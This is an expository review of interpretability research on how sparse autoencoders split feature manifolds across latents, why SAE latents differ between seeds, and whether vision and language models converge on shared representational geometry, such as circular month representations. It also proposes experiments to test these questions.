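If an SAE splits a manifold across many latents, a researcher has to identify which ones belong together. Comparing decoder directions works poorly under capture, where latents from the same manifold may have perpendicular directions. Raw co-activation can also be misleading, since two latents may be active together only because both accompany a third.

Bhalla and colleagues use the Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. They set $s_i$ to 1 if latent $i$ is active and −1 if it isn't. In this model, the log-odds that latent $i$ is active depend on the states of all the others:

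$$\log\frac{P(s_i = 1 \mid \text{other latents})}{P(s_i = -1 \mid \text{other latents})} = 2h_i + 2\sum_{k \neq i} J_{ik}\, s_k$$

The term $h_i$ accounts for how often latent $i$ is active. The coupling $J_{ij}$ measures how strongly latents $i$ and $j$ depend on each other, given all the other latents. An algorithm then groups latents with strong couplings, whether positive or negative. Mostly positive couplings within a group suggest capture, mostly negative ones suggest shattering, and a mixture suggests dilution.

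The researchers compared five measures of similarity on nine latents, three each for colours, days and temperature. Couplings and conditional co-activation separated the three groups best, while decoder cosines and ordinary correlations failed to separate them. The test was small, and the researchers had used labels to choose the latents. Applied to a whole SAE without labels, the method produced groups for temperature, colour, political bias and, unexpectedly, the degree of measurement error in scientific text. Bhalla and colleagues call such regrouping a workaround, because latents that respond to several things blur the couplings.

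*Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) goes back to decoder directions but groups those that lie in the same low-dimensional subspace, instead of those that point the same way. This should work well for tiling, since eight directions are very unlikely to lie in one plane by chance. It should work less well for compact capture, because any three directions span at most three dimensions, even if they are unrelated.

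Neither method tests the continuity null. Latents for French, German and Japanese text would have strong negative couplings because a passage is usually in one language, but this would not be evidence of a smooth path between them. Order within the group would be better evidence. If latents tile a curve and overlap, each should be active together with its neighbours and rarely with distant latents, whereas separate alternatives need not have any order.

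### Do manifolds explain why seeds disagree?

Bhalla and colleagues suggest that SAEs with different seeds learn different latents because many tilings or sets of axes describe the same manifold equally well. This can happen with a circle, but the circle doesn't produce the kind of instability that researchers have measured.

Gerasimov and colleagues measured stability by decoder direction. Eight latents evenly spaced around a circle count as stable by this measure, however the SAE rotates the arrangement, and only their activity changes from seed to seed. If SAEs tiled curves this cleanly, latents would have stable directions and unstable activity, but the measured instability is in the directions.

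An SAE that captures a manifold within a larger space can learn unstable directions. Suppose two SAEs describe the same subspace with perpendicular axes, using one latent for each end of each axis, and their axes are rotated at random relative to each other. In three dimensions, a latent in one SAE has a cosine similarity above 0.7 with some latent in the other about 90% of the time. This falls to about 16% in ten dimensions and less than 1% in twenty. Manifolds could explain latents that almost never reappear if each manifold occupied well over ten dimensions, but the examples in the literature, such as weekdays and colours, seem to need only a few. Latents could also become unstable by mixing a manifold with other features. But instability doesn't require a continuous manifold, since crowded discrete features caused it in an artificial example by Gerasimov and colleagues.

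Bhalla and colleagues come closest to testing their own claim in an appendix that compares SAEs of different types. They found weak agreement between decoder directions, but strong agreement between the latents' activities on inputs from one manifold. They conclude that SAEs preserve the geometry but not the individual latents. However, they did not compare SAEs of the same type trained from different seeds. Seven separate clusters could also produce strong agreement, since any SAE that reconstructs the clusters well has to distinguish them.

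The main rival explanation is that training fails to find the best dictionary, in a different way each time. Exchanging latents between SAEs can distinguish the two explanations. If two SAEs tile a circle with eight latents each, offset by half a step, replacing all eight latents of one with those of the other leaves the error at 5.0%. Replacing only four adjacent ones raises it to 5.8%, because the mixed set has a wide gap on one side and crowded latents on the other. If the disagreement came from failed training, some latents would be worse than their counterparts, and replacing just those would reduce the error.

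No published study appears to have tried this exchange, but Gerasimov and colleagues ran a related experiment. They pooled latents from several SAEs, removed near-duplicates and initialized a new SAE with those most likely to reappear. After brief further training, it reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary SAE, while one initialized with the latents least likely to reappear remained much worse. Most unstable latents are therefore dispensable. But the further training also moved some stable latents towards less reproducible directions, which suggests that those directions help reconstruction and are not just failures.

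That is some evidence that failed training isn't the whole explanation, but crowded discrete features would also produce it. To tell crowded features from a continuum, a researcher could take a concept with a known manifold, such as temperature, and mark where each SAE's latents fall along it. Over many seeds, the positions should spread out if the features form a continuum, and cluster at the same few places if they are discrete and far enough apart to resolve. The 96 SAEs that Gerasimov and colleagues trained on GPT-2 would be enough for a first attempt, if GPT-2 has a suitable manifold at that layer. A proper test should also vary the order of the training data, which was the same for all 96.

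## Geometry that different models share

Two models could represent temperature along the same curve even if their SAEs divide it into latents that don't match. Researchers detect this by comparing how the models arrange the same set of inputs. If the representation of 15 degrees lies between those of 10 and 20 in both models, they share some geometry.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

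In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed that neural networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they become more capable, even if some learn from images and others from text. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's idea that the things we perceive are imperfect copies of ideal forms.

The essay *Representational Convergence is not One Thing* explains their theoretical argument. Some training methods give inputs $a$ and $b$ vectors whose dot product approximates their pointwise mutual information, plus a constant:

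$$\mathrm{PMI}(a,b) = \log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

PMI is zero if $a$ and $b$ occur together as often as they would by chance, and positive if they do so more often. If photographs and captions both recorded the world without losing information, guitars and stages would have the same PMI in each, and image models and language models would learn the same geometry. But a caption leaves out most of what a photograph shows, so the argument is a reason to expect some similarity, not full convergence.

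Huh and colleagues compared vision models with language models using 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. For each image, they found its 10 nearest neighbours in a vision model and its caption's 10 nearest neighbours in a language model, then calculated the share of neighbours that the two sets had in common. This share was higher for more capable language models.

### How width and depth inflate similarity

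*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that larger models can score higher on many similarity measures even if they have nothing in common.

One cause is width, the number of entries in each activation. Suppose two models have widths $d_x$ and $d_y$, and their activations on $n$ inputs are independent noise with variance 1. Every true covariance between an entry in one model and an entry in the other is zero, but each estimate has an expected square of $1/(n-1)$. Summed over the whole matrix $C$ of estimated covariances, this gives

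$$E\lVert C \rVert^2 = \frac{d_x d_y}{n-1}$$

This affects global measures such as linear centred kernel alignment (CKA). CKA centres each model's activations, takes the dot products between all pairs of inputs, and computes the cosine between the two models' lists of dot products. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact average CKA when the inputs are paired at random. By this formula, with 1,024 inputs, two unrelated sets of normally distributed noise would have a CKA of about 0.5 at a width of 1,024 and about 0.8 at a width of 4,096. Real activations have a lower baseline because most of their variance lies in fewer directions.

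Neighbour overlap doesn't have this problem. If each input has $k$ neighbours among the other $n-1$, unrelated models share $k/(n-1)$ of them on average. For $k$ = 10 and $n$ = 1,001, that is 0.01, whatever the models' widths.

Depth also inflates scores, because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. If unrelated layers had independent, normally distributed scores, the highest of 144 scores would typically be about 2.6 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of 1,600 about 3.4. Neighbouring layers are similar, so the real effect is smaller, but it still raises scores more for deeper models.

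### Calibrated similarity

To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues used a permutation test that repeats the search over layers after each shuffle. If $s$ is the real score, $s_{\max}$ is the highest possible score and $\tau$ is the 95th percentile of the shuffled scores together with the real one, the calibrated score is

$$s_{\mathrm{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s - \tau}{s_{\max} - \tau},\ 0\right)$$

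With $s_{\max}$ = 1, a raw score of 0.6 and a threshold of 0.5 give a calibrated score of 0.2.

They applied this to 204 pairs, each with one vision model and one language model, and measured how strongly similarity correlated with the language model's capability:

| Measure | Correlation before calibration | Correlation after calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance (compares overall shape) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
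| Neighbour overlap | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

Gröger and colleagues concluded that models converge on which inputs are neighbours, but not on the distances between them or on global geometry. They called this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. However, a correlation of 0.45 is still a trend, though a much weaker one.

Calibration can also remove a real trend. Shi and colleagues point out that the threshold for CKA tends to depend on the layers with the highest chance scores, which may not be the layers that match best. Suppose a small model has a raw score of 0.30 and a threshold of 0.10, while a larger one has a raw score of 0.35 and a threshold of 0.20. Their calibrated scores are 0.22 and 0.19, so the smaller model now scores higher. In the LLaMA-1 family, calibration changed the correlation between model size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85, although this family had only three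 sizes. In the Pythia family, the correlation changed only from 0.93 to 0.89.

When Shi and colleagues compared fixed layers instead of searching for the best match, calibration did not reverse the trend in any of four model families. However, the trend depended on how they scaled the activations. In the BLOOMZ family, a different scaling method changed it from 0.70 to −1.00. It is therefore still unclear whether the global geometry of vision and language models converges.

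*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that some global structure does converge. The paper connects each model's inputs with a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the smallest total length that joins every input. Larger models shared more links, even after calibration. But Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the shared links joined an input to its nearest neighbour, so this measure mostly repeats the local one.

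The evidence on distances is clearer. You et al. gave less weight to shared neighbours if the two models placed them at different distances. When a 10% difference in distance cut a shared neighbour's weight to about 0.39, overlap fell to 39% of its original value. Stricter settings also flattened the trend in overlap with model size.

### Coarse and fine agreement

Neighbour overlap can exceed chance even if models agree only on broad categories. Suppose two models group 1,001 inputs into the same seven equal clusters but arrange the inputs within each cluster in unrelated ways. Each input has 142 others in its cluster, so the average overlap for $k$ = 10 is 10/142, or about 0.07, which is seven times the chance level of 0.01.

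*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) found something similar between vision and language models. For $k$ = 10, the overlap fell from 0.135 with 1,024 candidate neighbours to 0.008 with 15 million, because each model found closer neighbours, which usually differed between the models. The overlap stayed stable only when $k$ was always 1% of the candidates, roughly the proportion Huh and colleagues had used. The paper also found that alignment with vision models levelled off for recent language models that did better on reasoning benchmarks.

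Models trained on the same kind of data agree much more closely. Shi and colleagues measured neighbour overlap on 256 to 16,384 captioned images and estimated how fast it fell as the set grew. Their median slopes imply the following:

| Models compared | Overlap left after a 64-fold increase in inputs |
|---|---|
| Vision and language models | 9% |
| Different vision models | 42% |
| Pythia-410M models with different seeds | 96% |
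| Chance | 1.6% |

Koepke and colleagues likewise found that six language models from several families largely agreed on which captions were most alike within a single category of image. The rank correlations between their similarity scores were 0.94–0.98.

These results bear more directly on the correspondence null than the comparisons between images and text do. They count against a strong form of it, in which every language model organises text in its own way, but they compare how models arrange inputs, not which features the models have. Captions that share many words might be neighbours in almost any network, so untrained language models would be a useful baseline. Neighbour overlap doesn't test the continuity null, because two models can have the same neighbours whether the inputs lie in clusters or along a smooth curve.

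### Why months form a circle

The months of the year are a more specific example of shared geometry. Engels and colleagues found them arranged in a circle in GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, and Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues found the same in Gemma-2-2B (*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, 2026). Twelve points placed at random around a circle would be in calendar order about once in 20 million tries, so chance can't explain the agreement.

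Karkada and colleagues trace the circle to a pattern in text. How much more often than chance two months appear near each other depends almost entirely on how far apart they are in the year. This property is called translation symmetry, because shifting both months by the same amount changes nothing:

$$P_{ij} = P_i P_j\, C(\text{distance between } i \text{ and } j)$$

Here $P_{ij}$ is the probability that words $i$ and $j$ occur near each other, $P_i$ and $P_j$ are their separate probabilities, and $C$ is the same function for every pair.

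A smaller example shows why this gives a circle. Word embeddings such as word2vec learn vectors whose dot products approximate PMI. Suppose the PMI is 1 for a season with itself, 0 for neighbouring seasons and −1 for opposite ones. The vectors winter = (1, 0), spring = (0, 1), summer = (−1, 0) and autumn = (0, −1) reproduce these values exactly and lie on a circle in seasonal order.

With more words and a less convenient $C$, the solution has further components that go through two, three or more cycles a year. If $C$ falls exponentially with distance, the component with $n$ cycles has an amplitude of roughly

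$$a_n = \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma}{1 + \sigma^2 \pi^2 n^2}}$$

where $\sigma$ sets how quickly $C$ falls, measured in half-years. For $\sigma$ = 1, the second component is about half as large as the first. The circle therefore dominates, and the others add ripples to it.

Historical years don't wrap around, so the theory predicts an open, curved line for them. Karkada and colleagues found one in embeddings trained on Wikipedia and in Gemma-2-2B. In the Wikipedia embeddings, the curve has kinks at the two world wars because so many articles discuss them that the symmetry breaks down there. These kinks are good evidence that the geometry reflects the text.

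The circle doesn't depend on months appearing together. In co-occurrence counts for 25,000 words, Karkada and colleagues set the count for every pair of months to the level expected by chance, as if they had deleted all the sentences that mention two months. Embeddings with 1,000 dimensions still placed the months in a circle in the right order (leaving out "May", which has another meaning), because many other words are seasonal. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the reverse. The edit changed only 144 of 625 million entries, too few to erase a pattern spread across so much of the vocabulary. Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to recover the circle, but number words such as "one" and "two" were not.

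This experiment edited the statistics behind word embeddings but did not retrain a language model on the shortened text, so it remains a prediction that a language model's circle would survive in the same way.

In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) argue, according to Bassi and Tomar's summary, that features are manifolds and that the cosine similarity between activations reflects the manifold's geometry. On a circle, for example, the cosine between two points determines the shorter distance between them along the curve. If this holds generally, researchers could compare manifolds in two models without first aligning their axes.

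### What a shared circle implies for the two nulls

A circle of months shared across models is evidence against the correspondence null for that concept, but it doesn't show whether the circle is discrete or continuous. In the example with four seasons, the theory determines where the four words go but doesn't require anything to lie between them. Weekdays also form a circle in several models, yet steering experiments suggest that Llama and Mistral treat them as seven separate states.

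The theory suggests a test of the arcs, because it treats the time of year as a continuous variable and gives every seasonal word its own place in the year. "Halloween" should fall between October and November, and "Easter" usually between March and April. If language models placed many such words at the right dates, the points between months on the arcs would have intermediate meanings. As in the proposed temperature experiment, the researcher should read the activations at a later word that all the prompts share.

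### Shared patterns without a shared mechanism

If two models have similar geometry because they learned from similar text, they may still use it differently. They may not even use it at all, as Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *Convergent Evolution*. In every language model and word embedding the researchers examined, the vectors for the numbers 0 to 999 had patterns that repeated every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. But the same patterns appeared in a count of how often each number occurs in text, presumably because round numbers are more common.

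Fu and colleagues then trained models with about 300 million parameters on the same 10 billion tokens and tested whether a linear classifier could read a number's last digit from its vector. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, a Transformer scored 85. An LSTM, an older type of recurrent network, scored near 0 even though its repeating pattern was stronger than the Transformer's, because its vectors for numbers with the same last digit varied too much for the classifier to detect the pattern.

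Moving number sequences into unrelated texts in the Transformer's training data lowered its score to 29. Replacing each number with one drawn at random, in proportion to its overall frequency, lowered the score to chance. The repeating patterns remained after both changes. Two models can therefore share a striking pattern simply because both have learned how common each number is.

Whether models learn the same patterns also depends on the training task. Models trained only to add numbers below 1,000, each a single token, learned patterns that differed between seeds and optimizers. Models trained to add numbers of up to nine digits, split into several tokens, all learned the same patterns. Fu and colleagues explain that each output token in the longer problems requires addition modulo 1,000, while single-token addition can be solved in many ways. A feature may therefore be universal only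 where the training task has few solutions.

Even when models share a geometry and use it, they may compute it differently. Bassi and Tomar compared Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-4B on the indentation of Python code. Linear classifiers read the indentation level from all three with about 94% accuracy. The researchers then measured how much each attention head, the part of a layer that brings in information from other tokens, rearranged the distances between levels. On a scale where 0 means no rearrangement, the highest score for any head was 0.80 in Qwen, and 0.21 and 0.33 in the Gemma models.

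Qwen has 1,152 heads and Gemma-2-2B only 208, so some of this gap could come from taking a maximum over more heads. But the ratio of the highest score to the average was similar in all three models, so Qwen's heads also rearranged the levels more on average. The models seem to share information about indentation but process it differently, although this experiment did not test whether the heads' rearrangement affects the models' output.

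### Comparing models trained on different text

Researchers could test how much shared geometry comes from the text by training models on two collections that differ in a known way, such as British and Australian newspapers. "Beach" should occur more often near "July" in the British text and near "January" in the Australian text. If the geometry comes from the text, both groups of models should arrange the months in the same circle but place "beach" on opposite sides of it. If "beach" ended up in the same place in both, the difference in co-occurrence could not explain its position.

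The same idea can be applied to the whole vocabulary. For each collection, the researcher builds word embeddings directly from co-occurrence counts and uses them to predict how similar the language model will consider words $i$ and $j$. If $s_{ij}^A$ is the real similarity in model A and $\hat{s}_{ij}^A$ is the prediction from A's own text, the unexplained part is

$$r_{ij}^A = s_{ij}^A - \hat{s}_{ij}^A$$

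The researcher then correlates $r_{ij}^A$ with $r_{ij}^B$ over many pairs of words. A correlation near zero would mean that co-occurrence explains most of the geometry the models share. A high correlation would point to another cause, such as word order, the tokenizer or the architecture. The predictions should come from embeddings rather than from the count for each pair alone, since the months still form a circle even when the counts for pairs of months are at chance.

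All the models should have the same architecture and tokenizer at first, so that only the training text differs. The researcher also needs to train several models on each collection, using different random seeds, and a third group on different articles from the same British newspapers. Without that group, a difference between the British and Australian models could come from training on different articles rather than from the seasons those articles describe.
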